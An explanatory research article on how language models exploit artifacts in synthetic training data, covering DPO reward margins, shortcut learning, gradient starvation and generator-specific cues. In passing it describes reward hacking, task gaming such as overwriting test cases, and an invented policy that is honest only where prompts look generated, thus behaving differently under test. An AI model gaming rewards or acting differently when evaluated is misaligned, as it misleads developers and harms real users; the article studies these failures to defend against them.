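# Reward hacking on artifacts of synthetic data, and diverse generation and discriminator ensembles as defences

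## What is an artifact of synthetic data, and when does relying on one count as reward hacking?

Synthetic data is material that a program, called the generator, produces for training or testing a machine-learning model, in place of material that people wrote or labelled. The generator is now usually a large language model, but it can also be a script that fills in templates. Developers turned to synthetic data largely because human data is slow and expensive to collect. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces this change through instruction datasets, from Natural Instructions, which held 61 tasks with human-written instructions and 193,000 worked instances, to later datasets that leave much more of that writing to models.

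The simplest use of synthetic data is supervised fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a model to reproduce good responses to a set of prompts. Another use is preference pairs, which consist of a chosen response that training should favour and a rejected response to the same prompt. In *Human or Synthetic?* (2026), one language model writes the responses and a larger one labels them as chosen or rejected. Generators also supply tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts and a numerical reward determines which attempts become more likely. *ReSyn* (2026) generates reasoning problems together with code that checks the answers, while *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) generates tool-use tasks and has a language model play the user and the environment. Finally, developers generate test scenarios, especially for situations that would be dangerous to stage. *A Survey on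 Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) mentions safety-critical scenarios for self-driving cars.

### How a model learns from a reward

Researchers call the model being trained the policy, because they treat it as something that chooses outputs or actions. For some tasks, a program can check the output directly, as with a unit test or the answer to a sum. For others, developers train a second model, the reward model, to score preferred responses above rejected ones. They then train the policy to earn high scores from the reward model, usually with a penalty for drifting far from its starting point. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that when the preferences come from an AI judge, the policy is optimising against one model's approximation of human values, including its blind spots.

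Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the separate reward model. It trains the policy on the pairs themselves, raising the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. There is still a reward, but the policy's own probabilities define it. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, compute the reward of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ as

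$$\text{reward}(x,y) = \beta\cdot\frac{\log P_{\text{policy}}(y\mid x) - \log P_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)}{\text{length}(y)}$$

Here $P_{\text{policy}}$ is the probability that the policy assigns to the response, $P_{\text{start}}$ is the probability that a fixed reference model assigns to it, the length is in tokens, and $\beta$ is a scaling constant. A response has a high reward if the policy assigns it a higher probability than the reference model does. During training, developers watch the reward margin, which is the chosen response's reward minus the rejected one's, and the reward accuracy, which is the share of pairs where that margin is positive.

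A discriminator is a classifier that learns to distinguish between examples from two sources, such as generated and real conversations. An ensemble combines the scores of several models into one.

### Artifacts and shortcuts

An artifact is a regularity in generated data that comes from how the data was made and not from the task. For example, the generating model may overuse certain openings, or a template may always put the right option third. *Under the Surface* (Das, de Langis et al., 2024) uses the word more broadly, for any anomaly in generated data or divergence from the corresponding human data. It also separates first-order effects, which are differences in the data, from second-order effects, which are differences in the outputs of systems that use the data. The distinction is useful because an artifact can be harmless if no model comes to rely on it.

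Whether a feature of synthetic data is an artifact depends on the task. For example, if a prompt tells the model to write its final answer after a row of hash marks, the hash marks are part of the task. They are an artifact if the prompt doesn't ask for them and one generator tends to write them while another doesn't.

A model that relies on an artifact has learned a shortcut, a rule that works on the training data but is not the intended rule. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a small network that learned to separate pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. Rules based on shape, position or the number of white pixels (lower for the moons, which were smaller) would all fit these pictures. The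 network learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer predicted the shape.

Shortcuts are hard to catch because they also pass the usual test. Developers normally hold back part of a dataset and score the model on it, but in the held-back pictures the stars were still in the same two corners. Similarly, held-out examples from a generator carry the same artifacts as the training examples it produced, so a model that learned the shortcut can score as well on them as one that learned the intended rule.

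Artifacts do two kinds of harm. A label-linked artifact predicts the right answer or the preferred response within the training data, so a model learns the wrong rule. A source cue marks an example as generated, whatever its label. It may not help a model choose between two generated answers, but it lets the model tell generated situations from real ones and act differently in each. This matters most for safety tests, which are meant to predict behaviour outside the test.

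The same regularity can both mark where data came from and predict its label. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan. The token marked only the source, but pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, so the source predicted the diagnosis. Source would also predict the label in a dataset whose chosen responses all came from people and whose rejected responses all came from a model.

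### An invented example: "Actually"

In this invented example, a developer wants a model that corrects users when they are wrong. A generator writes 10,000 prompts in which a user asserts something false. For each prompt, it writes an honest answer as the chosen response and a flattering answer that agrees with the user as the rejected one. The generator opens 95 per cent of its honest answers with "Actually", but only 2 per cent of its flattering ones.

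If the generator writes the two answers independently, a rule that uses only the first word now picks the honest answer in 96.5 per cent of pairs. In 93.1 per cent, only the honest answer opens with "Actually", so the rule picks it. In another 6.8 per cent, both answers open that way or neither does, and a coin toss gets half of those right. A general formula from Curci and colleagues also gives 96.5 per cent. Such a rule is a partial-input baseline, a classifier given too little of each example to do the task, so accuracy well above chance means that the labels leak.

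DPO on these pairs can teach the policy to check the user's claim and correct it, to start with "Actually", or to do some mixture of the two. Making one opening word more likely is a small change that raises the reward of nearly every chosen response at once, and that alone can bring reward accuracy to about 96 per cent. A policy that had learned honesty but made occasional mistakes might have the same accuracy, and held-out pairs from the generator would not help to tell the two policies apart. The developer can tell them apart by swapping the openings, so that the flattering answers usually start with "Actually" and the honest ones mostly don't. The first-word rule's accuracy then drops to 3.5 per cent, while the accuracy of a policy that judges content should hardly change.

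The shortcut fails on real questions in more than one way. If a user writes that antibiotics will clear up their cold, the policy may answer "Actually, that's a sensible plan", which has the favoured opening but isn't honest. Another user may write, correctly, that antibiotics do nothing for a cold. Because "Actually" usually introduces a contradiction, starting with it may lead the policy to wrongly correct this user. Nothing in the training prompts discouraged this, because they never included a user who was right. A reward model trained on the same pairs could have the same fault and score "Actually, you're right" above a plain "No, colds are viral" as a reply to the first user. Reinforcement learning would then push the policy towards the answers the reward model overrates.

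The set could also contain a source cue. Suppose every generated user gives a full name and writes in flawless sentences. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so these features can't predict which one is chosen. But if the developer also trains the policy on ratings from real users, who often reward flattery, the policy can learn to be honest when the prose is flawless and to flatter when it isn't. An honesty test from the same generator would not detect the flattery. The realism win rate is a rough measure of how visible such cues are. It is how often a judge who sees a generated transcript and a real one picks the generated one as real. A judge who can't tell them apart would pick the generated one about 50 per cent of the time.

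### The dispute over "reward hacking"

Researchers disagree about how much of this deserves the name. The strictest account compares the proxy reward, which training measures, with the true reward, which stands for what the developer wants. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, whose conference version has the title *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, call the two rewards hackable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

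$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

where $J$ is a policy's expected total reward. Moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one. Their illustration is a robot that cleans a house with three equally important rooms, under a proxy that counts only the attic. Cleaning the bedroom and kitchen has a true reward of 2 and a proxy reward of 0. Cleaning just the attic has a true reward of 1 and a proxy reward of 1, so the proxy favours the worse policy.

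By this test almost every proxy is hackable. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all stochastic policies, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. For a finite set of policies, the corrected form of the theorem in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) shows that a non-trivial unhackable proxy exists as long as the policies' visit counts (how often each one takes each action in each state) do not all lie on one line. These results concern what could go wrong with a proxy and don't establish whether a particular training run did go wrong.

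Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider the demand for an unhackable proxy too restrictive and define reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as the model before reinforcement learning. The proxy must correlate with the true reward over the situations the base policy encounters. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy achieves a lower true reward than the base policy. In their traffic simulator, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes as long as cars drive the way people do. Optimising it produced autonomous cars that blocked the on-ramps so that the motorway flowed freely. In a language-model experiment, the true reward fell from 16.37 to 9.16 when optimisation was unrestrained, although a larger reward model stood in for the true reward.

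Other papers define reward hacking more broadly. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) requires only an "effective but unintended way to obtain reward". Wang and colleagues count wordiness, flattery and formatting tricks as reward hacking. Curci and colleagues apply the term when reward margin and accuracy rise without a corresponding improvement on benchmarks, even if no measure gets worse. A slightly broader definition would cover any learned shortcut.

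*Confusion around the term reward hacking*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to using the term this broadly. It distinguishes training that reinforces behaviour the developers never wanted rewarded from "task gaming", in which a model cheats on a task it was given in words, for example by overwriting the test cases. Task gaming can arise without any faulty reward. The post also objects to assigning an implicit reward to supervised training and then calling every resulting fault reward hacking. That objection applies less clearly to DPO, because DPO's implicit reward has an exact formula and developers track it.

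Every label in the "Actually" example is correct, so the example seems to fit the description of goal misgeneralisation in *Proof-of-Use* (2025) as the pursuit of unintended objectives "despite correct training feedback". But the feedback covers only the pairs in the dataset, and hardly any of them contains a flattering answer that opens with "Actually", so a reward learned from the pairs can be badly wrong about such answers. The same failure is therefore misgeneralisation when judged against the labels and reward hacking when judged against the learned reward.

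For generated data, the most useful definition of reward hacking is raising the measured reward without the improvement that the reward was meant to measure. A narrower definition, which requires the true reward to fall, would miss cases where an artifact raises the score without visible harm, as artifacts often can. A broader definition, which counts every shortcut, would include classifiers that have no reward at all. The table applies all three definitions.

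| Case | Measured reward rises, true reward falls | Measured reward rises without matching improvement | Any learned shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented: policy opens with "Actually" and flatters more than before | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Invented: policy opens with "Actually" and is exactly as honest as before | No | Yes | Yes |
| Invented: policy becomes honest only where prompts look generated, and only those prompts count towards the measured reward | Only if real users get worse answers than before | Yes | Yes |
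| Curci and colleagues: DPO on pairs from two fixed models | For the half of the trained models whose benchmark scores fell | Yes, on their reading | Yes, on their reading |
| Geirhos and colleagues: stars and moons by position | No reward involved | No reward involved | Yes |

The fourth row calls for some caution because it uses benchmarks in place of the true reward, and Curci and colleagues did not remove the suspected artifacts to see whether performance recovered. They describe the training curves as consistent with reward hacking, and the evidence supports little more than that.

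A last case comes from reinforcement learning but falls outside both narrower definitions, because the shortcuts the agent learned did not earn it any reward it should not have had. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, trained an agent on factual questions, where web search helps, and on maths problems, where it doesn't. They attached a meaningless tag to the factual questions only. When the tag later appeared on school maths problems, the agent's rate of web searches rose by 39.2 percentage points, but its accuracy was 83.0 per cent with the tag and 84.4 without. The reward measured correct answers, which the needless searches did not increase. In another run, a different cue, an instruction about answer format, lowered accuracy on the same problems from 93.4 to 81.6 per cent, but the measured reward would have fallen along with the true one.

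## Why does a model learn the generator's habits instead of the task?

Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes a model in small steps that each tend to lower its average error on the training examples. The model can therefore learn any rule that lowers this error, whether or not the developer intended it. Which rule it learns depends largely on how quickly each one reduces the error and how much error remains. A generator's habits can reduce the error quickly and leave little of it, because they are easy to detect and in some datasets predict the label almost perfectly.

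### How an easy cue displaces a harder rule

Take a reward model that learns from the invented "Actually" pairs. Its usual loss on one pair is

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad \sigma(m) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

where $m$ is the reward margin. The push to widen the margin further is the slope of this curve, $1-\sigma(m)$. It is 0.5 at a margin of 0, where the model can't tell the two responses apart, and about 0.05 at a margin of 3.

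At the start of training, every margin is near 0, so every pair pushes with strength 0.5 towards any feature that separates its two responses. The model learns the opening word first because detecting it takes almost no computation and it points to the honest answer in 93.1 per cent of pairs, whereas judging honesty means checking a different fact for every prompt. Once the opening word contributes a margin of 3, those 93.1 per cent of pairs push with a strength of only 0.05. The 6.8 per cent in which both answers or neither open with "Actually" still push at 0.5. The average push towards honesty has therefore dropped from 0.5 to about 0.08 before the model has learned anything about honesty. The model can still learn to judge honesty, but more slowly, and developers often stop training after a fixed number of steps.

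Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues analysed this effect in *Gradient Starvation* (2020). The term "gradient starvation" comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). They trained a small network to separate two groups of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the groups, the network used both coordinates and learned a curved boundary. When they shifted the points slightly to open a narrow gap that a straight line could pass through, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, a different optimiser and the usual forms of regularisation did not restore the curved boundary. They also proved, for a simplified network with two coupled features of unequal strength, that strengthening the stronger feature reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one.

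According to Geirhos and colleagues, a network's architecture, training data and optimisation method, as well as the loss, determine which solutions are easy for it to learn. In their stars-and-moons example, a convolutional network could not have used position as a shortcut, because it applies the same detectors everywhere in an image.

The strongest early evidence that networks prefer simple rules comes from *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020). They measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible using that feature alone. In their synthetic datasets, one coordinate needed a single piece, while the others arranged the two classes in alternating bands and needed several. Every coordinate predicted the label perfectly, yet the networks used only the simplest one.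 Scrambling all the others made no difference to the predictions, even when there were 249 complex coordinates and only one simple one. Similarly, when images placed a handwritten digit above a photograph of a car or truck, the networks used the digit and ignored the photograph, although one of them reached 95.4 per cent accuracy when it had to classify the photographs alone.

Shah and colleagues then made the simple coordinate noisy, so that it could give at most 95 per cent accuracy while the complex ones still gave 100. The networks kept using the noisy coordinate and scored about 94 to 95 per cent on new examples. Without that coordinate in the data, the same networks learned the complex features and scored 100 per cent. The 5 per cent of examples that the noisy coordinate gets wrong should have pushed the networks towards the better rule, but they probably memorised most of these examples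 instead, because their training accuracy was between 98.4 and 99.9 per cent, which is more than the noisy coordinate allows. Once the networks had memorised them, little training error was left to make them learn the harder rule.

### What later work changed

A network with a shortcut available can still learn the intended features, although these results suggested otherwise. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko and Izmailov, 2022) found that networks that seemed to depend heavily on a shortcut had often learned the intended features too, but gave them too little weight in the final layer. Retraining only that layer, on a small set of examples where the shortcut failed, recovered much of the lost performance. However, according to the theory in *Freeze then Train* (2022), ordinary training learns the intended features only if they are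 much less noisy than the shortcut features. Generated text may not meet that condition, since the presence of a formatting mark is usually clearer than the quality of an answer.

A second revision is that a feature's quantity in the input, as well as its simplicity, affects whether a model relies on it. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, how easily a model can extract it from the input. Both simplicity and quantity contribute to availability. In one experiment, they gave a network images with a circle and a square whose colours both indicated the class. When the circle covered four times the area of the square, the network relied more on the circle's colour, even when it was the less reliable indicator. Linear models showed little of this bias,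 and among nonlinear networks it grew with depth. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measured higher availability for shortcuts that correlated more strongly with the true label, so the two properties also interact. If the effect of quantity carries over to text, a model should be more likely to learn a habit that recurs throughout a response, such as bold type or bulleted lists, than one confined to the opening word.

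Most of this evidence comes from small networks and artificial data. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that earlier studies used semi-synthetic datasets because nobody had a general definition of a feature. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for more study of training dynamics, reviews findings that language models match the frequencies of single words very early in training and soon afterwards learn which words tend to follow which. It also suggests that networks may favour patterns because they occur disproportionately often, and that these patterns happen to be simple. Either explanation would cover a generator's habits, which are both simple and frequent.

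The third revision deals with the amount of data. Geirhos and colleagues wrote that adding data rarely removes shortcuts. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, give conditions under which it does. They treat a trained network as if it had picked the rule with the lowest total cost:

$$\text{total cost} = \text{bits to describe the rule} + N \times \text{extra bits per example}$$

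$N$ is the number of training examples, and the extra bits measure how much worse the rule predicts the labels than the best possible rule. A simple shortcut takes few bits to describe but adds extra bits for every example, so a more accurate rule needs fewer bits in total once $N$ is large enough.

In the "Actually" pairs, the first-word rule costs about 0.08 extra bits per pair, nearly all of it from the pairs where the openings match. If a perfect honesty rule takes 2,000 more bits to describe, it becomes the cheaper rule at about 25,000 pairs. The developer in the example had only 10,000. (The 2,000 is invented, and nobody knows the real figure for a language model.)

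The same formula also predicts that if a complicated rule that depends on the source of the data predicts the labels better than the intended rule does, enough data will favour the complicated rule. Marty and colleagues tested both predictions on images of handwritten digits, with colour as a simple shortcut and a set of watermarks as a complicated one. The dataset sizes at which the theory predicted a switch correlated at 0.976 with those at which networks switched, although the networks switched gradually. Marty and colleagues also suggest that pretraining makes complex rules easier to learn, because a pretrained model already contains much of what those rules need. A language model pretrained on a wide range of text may therefore need far fewer pairs to learn honesty than a network trained from scratch, and results from small networks of that kind could overstate the danger for it.

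### Preference pairs from two fixed generators

Some preference datasets are built in a way that seems to favour a rule about which model wrote the response. Geng and colleagues' delta learning hypothesis (2025) holds that a developer can build useful preference pairs without a judge. A larger model writes the chosen response and a smaller model from the same family writes the rejected one. The chosen responses needn't be better than what the trained model could already write, as long as they are clearly better than the rejected ones and the noise is small. The method is inexpensive, and according to Curci and colleagues it has often produced gains comparable to those from judged data.

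The label in such a dataset records which model wrote the response. Suppose the larger model's answer is better in 80 per cent of pairs. A perfect judge of quality would agree with 80 per cent of the labels, but a rule that recognised the larger model's writing would agree with all of them. According to Marty and colleagues, more data of this kind should eventually favour recognising the larger model's writing.

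Curci and colleagues work out how much a single habit reveals. Let $f$ be a feature that a response either has or lacks, such as a bulleted list. The generator of the chosen responses shows it at a rate $p_c$ and the generator of the rejected ones at a rate $p_r$. A rule that sees only $f$ picks the response that has it, and tosses a coin if both or neither do. If the generators write independently, the rule is right with probability

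$$p_c(1-p_r) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[p_c p_r + (1-p_c)(1-p_r)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(p_c - p_r)$$

If the rejected generator shows the feature more often, the rule can pick the response without it, so the general result is

$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If the feature appears in 90 per cent of chosen responses and 20 per cent of rejected ones, only the chosen response has it in 72 per cent of pairs. In another 26 per cent the two responses match, and a coin toss gets half of those right. The accuracy is 72 + 13 = 85 per cent.

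The formula does not require the independence assumption. Let $f_c$ and $f_r$ indicate whether the feature is present (1) or absent (0) in each of the two responses. The rule's expected score on a pair is $(1 + f_c - f_r)/2$, and its average over the dataset depends only on the two rates. The formula therefore also covers pairs in which one model writes both responses, with the first in its context as it writes the second.

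The formula does not include the number of pairs. Its rates depend on the generators and the mix of prompts, so a larger dataset only makes the measured accuracy more precise. In the example with independent responses, the accuracy measured on 100 pairs would typically fall within about 2.5 percentage points of 85, and on 10,000 pairs within about 0.25. Occasional labelling mistakes, by contrast, have no consistent direction, so they tend to average out. As Curci and colleagues describe it, the original hypothesis allowed for that kind of noise but not for a bias repeated in every pair.

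### Cues that look harmless

A developer who checks whether bulleted lists predict the label across the whole dataset can miss a strong cue. Suppose half the prompts are mathematics and half are coding, and the two generators use lists at these invented rates:

| Prompts | Chosen generator | Rejected generator | Accuracy of the best rule using lists alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.8 | 0.2 | 80% |
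| Coding | 0.2 | 0.8 | 80% |
| All, ignoring the subject | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |

The gap is zero over the whole dataset. But the model's input includes the prompt, so it can learn to prefer lists in mathematics and avoid them in coding, and be right 80 per cent of the time in both. Curci and colleagues prove that the same formula holds within any group of prompts, using that group's rates. Balancing a feature across the dataset therefore doesn't remove it as a cue unless it is also balanced within every kind of prompt the model can distinguish.

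Weak cues can also add up. If one generator uses a certain phrase in 50 per cent of its responses and the other in 30 per cent, the phrase predicts the label only 60 per cent of the time. With 25 independent cues of that strength, a majority vote is right about 85 per cent of the time, and with 101 it is right about 98 per cent of the time. Real habits are correlated, since a generator that uses many headings probably uses a lot of bold type too, so each extra cue will help less. Still, removing the few most obvious habits may leave plenty of others for a model to use.

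### What happened in training

Curci and colleagues trained models with the length-normalised form of DPO. Its loss on a prompt $x$ with chosen response $y_c$ and rejected response $y_r$ is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\log\frac{P_{\text{policy}}(y_c\mid x)}{P_{\text{start}}(y_c\mid x)} - \frac{\beta}{|y_r|}\log\frac{P_{\text{policy}}(y_r\mid x)}{P_{\text{start}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

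where $|y|$ is a response's length in tokens. The expression in brackets is the reward margin, so this is the reward model's loss again, and the push on a pair fades in the same way once the margin is large.

Dividing by length affects how much a habit can enlarge the margin. In a chosen response of 200 tokens, with $\beta$ set to 10, making one opening word seven times as likely adds about 0.1 to the reward. That is enough to rank the pair correctly if nothing else separates the responses, but it leaves the push nearly unchanged, at about 0.48. Making 20 formatting tokens seven times as likely adds about 2, which cuts the push to about 0.12. Under this loss, habits that run through the whole response are therefore most likely to crowd out anything else.

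They took an existing preference dataset in which many models had written the responses and a language model had judged them. They kept the prompts and had a larger model write new chosen responses and a smaller model write new rejected ones. They did this with five pairs of generators from the Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 families, and trained each policy for 1,000 steps of 128 preference pairs. The table gives the change in average benchmark score, in percentage points.

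| Trained model | Judged data from many models | Single pair, average | Single pairs, worst to best |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B-SFT | +4.80 | −0.14 | −0.88 to +0.67 |
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | +3.18 | +0.55 | +0.15 to +1.32 |
| Gemma2-2B-it | +3.83 | +0.82 | +0.32 to +1.64 |
| Qwen1.5-4B-Chat | +2.64 | +0.15 | −1.02 to +0.98 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | +0.52 | +0.14 | −0.71 to +0.80 |
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | +1.14 | −2.99 | one pair only |
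| Aya-23-8B | +1.77 | +0.76 | one pair only |

The first row averages four benchmarks and the others seven. The single-pair average is lower than the score for the judged data in every row, although two of the five pairs for Mistral did slightly better than the judged data (+0.80 and +0.53 against +0.52). The OLMo2-1B-SFT result matters most because the original dataset was designed for that model, so a poor match between prompts and model is unlikely to explain the difference.

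Policies trained on single-pair data were better at predicting which response was the chosen one, but they gained less from training. Their reward accuracy during training was about 27 per cent higher, averaged over the trained models, generator pairs and learning rates.

Curci and colleagues then looked for cues that could explain this, including response length. The chosen response was longer in about 82 per cent of the Qwen3 pairs and 87 per cent of the Gemma 2 pairs, compared with 55 per cent in the judged data. In the two OLMo 2 sets it was longer in only 48 and 44 per cent. However, length does not account for the benchmark results, because OLMo2-1B-SFT improved slightly on both Qwen3 sets and got worse on both OLMo 2 sets, where length was a weak cue to which response was chosen.

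They also tested style, using responses to school maths problems. They trained a simple linear classifier to tell chosen from rejected responses using 11 formatting features, including boxed answers, rows of hash marks, bold text and the number of LaTeX symbols. They did this for an OLMo 2 pair with little difference in length and for another pair that they picked to show how extreme the bias can be. The classifier's AUROC was 83 per cent for the first and 100 per cent for the second. AUROC is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly drawn chosen response above a randomly drawn rejected one, so 50 per cent is chance and 100 per cent is perfect separation. For the second pair, the classifier could tell chosen from rejected by formatting alone, without checking the mathematics.

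### Did the cues cause the poor results?

The formula and the classifiers show that the cues were available, but not that the policies relied on them or that this is why the benchmark gains were small. Curci and colleagues infer this from the gap in reward accuracy, arguing that the prompts and the underlying difference in quality were the same in both settings. The prompts were the same, but different models wrote the responses, so the difference in quality may have differed between the settings.

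The labels also came from different procedures. In the judged data, a model compared the two responses. In the single-pair data, the larger model's response was always labelled as better, even when it contained a mistake and the smaller model's did not. Training on such pairs could hold back a policy that ignored style completely. The high reward accuracy doesn't rule this out, because it shows only that the single-pair labels were easier to predict, not what the policies used to predict them.

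The training settings also differed. High learning rates did so much damage on the single-pair data that Curci and colleagues extended the search to lower rates for it in later runs, to give the generated data a fair chance. They read this sensitivity to the learning rate as further evidence of unhealthy training. But a policy trained at a lower rate usually moves less from its starting point, which could explain part of the difference between small gains and large ones.

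The direct test would be to remove the style differences, retrain and see whether the benchmark gains return. Curci and colleagues consider this impractical for a large, varied dataset, because the relevant features change with the subject and nobody can list them all beforehand. The objection is fair for the whole dataset but weaker for the maths problems, where they had already listed 11 features that a script could standardise. They instead tested this indirectly by adding more generators without a judge, and the average score rose for three of the four models they tried.

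Another limit is that none of the trained models has more than 8 billion parameters. Curci and colleagues expect the mechanism to hold at larger scales because their theory doesn't depend on the size of the trained model. But the theory describes the data and doesn't predict how strongly a given model will use a cue. A larger model may be better at judging quality, recognising authorship, or both.

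Evidence from an intervention exists for reward models, though not for single-pair data. In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) edited the chosen responses in the HelpSteer3 preference dataset, using fixed rules that changed formatting, wordiness, tone or stock phrases and were meant to preserve the content. They trained reward models on the original pairs and used the edited versions only to test how the scores changed. Several kinds of edit shifted the reward margin substantially, and some reversed the preference. When they gave less weight during training to the pairs most sensitive to such edits, a 4-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy on the hard part of the RM-Bench benchmark rose from 41.3 to 50.0 per cent.

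Liu and colleagues raised the overall score from 69.0 to 73.1 by updating the weights during training, but weights calculated once, before training, lowered it to 66.4. This fits the account in which a model comes to rely on a cue during training, so nobody can tell from the untrained model which pairs will cause trouble. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their edits may occasionally have also altered useful information, in which case part of the shift in the margins would be justified.

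## Which artifacts have been found in generated data, and do trained models rely on them?

Researchers have found artifacts in most kinds of generated text they have examined, including single sentences, long answers, conversations and labels. Evidence that trained models rely on these artifacts is scarcer and more mixed, partly because the most common tests examine the data and not the model.

### How researchers look for artifacts

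The simplest test is a partial-input baseline, a model that sees only part of each input. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, used one on natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first (the premise) makes the second (the hypothesis) true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). Crowd workers had written three hypotheses for each premise, one per label. A simple text classifier that saw only the hypothesis chose the right label for about 67 per cent of the SNLI dataset and 53 per cent of MultiNLI, which draws on more varied sources, whereas guessing would have been right about a third of the time.

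Even if a classifier can predict the labels from the hypothesis alone, a model that sees both sentences may still do the task properly. A low score for that classifier doesn't show that the dataset is free of artifacts either, because some cues depend on both sentences. For example, if entailed hypotheses tend to reuse the premise's words, a classifier that never sees the premise can't detect the overlap.

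Style-only classifiers, like the one Curci and colleagues trained on maths responses, show whether style predicts the label or the source. The researcher has to decide in advance which features count as style, and some of those features may be part of the task.

Neither test involves the model that a developer wants to use. Testing that model on text with a cue removed or swapped, as in the "Actually" example, gives the most direct evidence of reliance, but only for cues that someone thought to change. The edit can also alter the meaning, or make the text so odd that the model fails for another reason.

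Researchers can check whether a model relies on artifacts, without first listing them, by testing it on data from a held-out generator, one that supplied none of the training data. If accuracy falls, the model may have relied on artifacts of the training generators, but the new data may also be harder or have less reliable labels. If accuracy holds, either the model has learned the task or the generators share the same artifacts.

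### Inference data written by language models

Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, repeated the SNLI data collection with language models in place of the crowd workers. They gave GPT-4, Llama-2 70B, Mistral 7B and PaLM 2 the workers' instructions and a third of the training premises. Each model wrote an entailed, a neutral and a contradictory hypothesis for every premise. Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 pairs from each model by hand and agreed with 94.3 per cent of GPT-4's labels, 89.7 per cent of Llama-2's and 83.7 per cent of Mistral's, compared with 92.7 per cent for SNLI. They dropped PaLM 2, whose figure was 77.0 per cent.

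This left three generated training sets of 133,629 pairs each. BERT, a small language model from 2018, was fine-tuned on each set to predict the label from the hypothesis alone. It reached 86 to 96 per cent accuracy on new hypotheses from the same generator, compared with 72 per cent on SNLI. The 72 per cent is a fairer comparison than the 67 per cent from 2018, which came from a simpler classifier. Accurate labels did not stop the hypotheses from revealing them, since GPT-4's labels passed the manual check slightly more often than SNLI's.

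Much of the leak came from a few words. A simple word-based classifier given only the ten most informative words scored above 60 per cent on every generated set, but barely beat guessing on SNLI. For the premise "Two women are hiking in the wilderness", GPT-4's contradiction was "Two women are swimming in a pool". The phrase "swimming in a pool" occurs more than 10,000 times in the training set GPT-4 generated, and "sitting on a bench" occurs more than 10,000 times in Mistral's. "Swimming" appears 16,281 times in GPT-4's hypotheses, and 92 per cent of the hypotheses containing it are contradictions. GPT-4 wrote about 44,500 contradictions, so roughly a third of them mention swimming.

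Each of these contradictions can be reasonable on its own, since someone who is hiking isn't swimming in a pool, but repeating them creates an artifact. SNLI's guidance told workers not to reuse the same sentence, but Proebsting and Poliak sent each premise in a separate request, so the models had no record of what they had already written. Other artifacts probably came from the prompt. In Llama-2's set, "Someone" appears almost exclusively in neutral hypotheses, and the prompt's example of a neutral hypothesis contains that word. Proebsting and Poliak tried only one prompt, and a different one might have produced different artifacts. They also deliberately left the data unfiltered, whereas many developers filter theirs.

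The artifacts carried over between datasets. BERT trained on SNLI's human-written hypotheses scored 88 per cent on GPT-4's hypotheses, compared with 72 per cent on SNLI. Classifiers trained on one generated set also did much better on the other generated sets than on SNLI. A test on a held-out generator would therefore miss many of these artifacts. Some of the overlap may arise because all the models received the same prompt and all the premises were photo captions.

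### Recognising which model wrote a text

Cues to a text's source seem to be at least as common as artifacts linked to its label, such as the giveaway words. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, collected 11,000 responses each from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, using prompts from the same collection. They fine-tuned a text-embedding model on 10,000 responses from each to identify which of the five chat models wrote a given text. It was right for 97.1 per cent of the remaining responses, compared with 20 per cent expected by chance.

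The result held up well across other models and prompts. The classifier's accuracy was 96.3 per cent for four smaller instruction-tuned models from different developers, and 87.3 per cent for their base versions, which had only been pretrained. It fell to 59.8 per cent for four sizes of one model, Qwen2.5, where chance is 25 per cent. When Sun and colleagues trained the classifier on responses to one collection of prompts and tested it on responses to another, it still scored between 88.3 and 99.1 per cent, so the cues are not specific to a topic.

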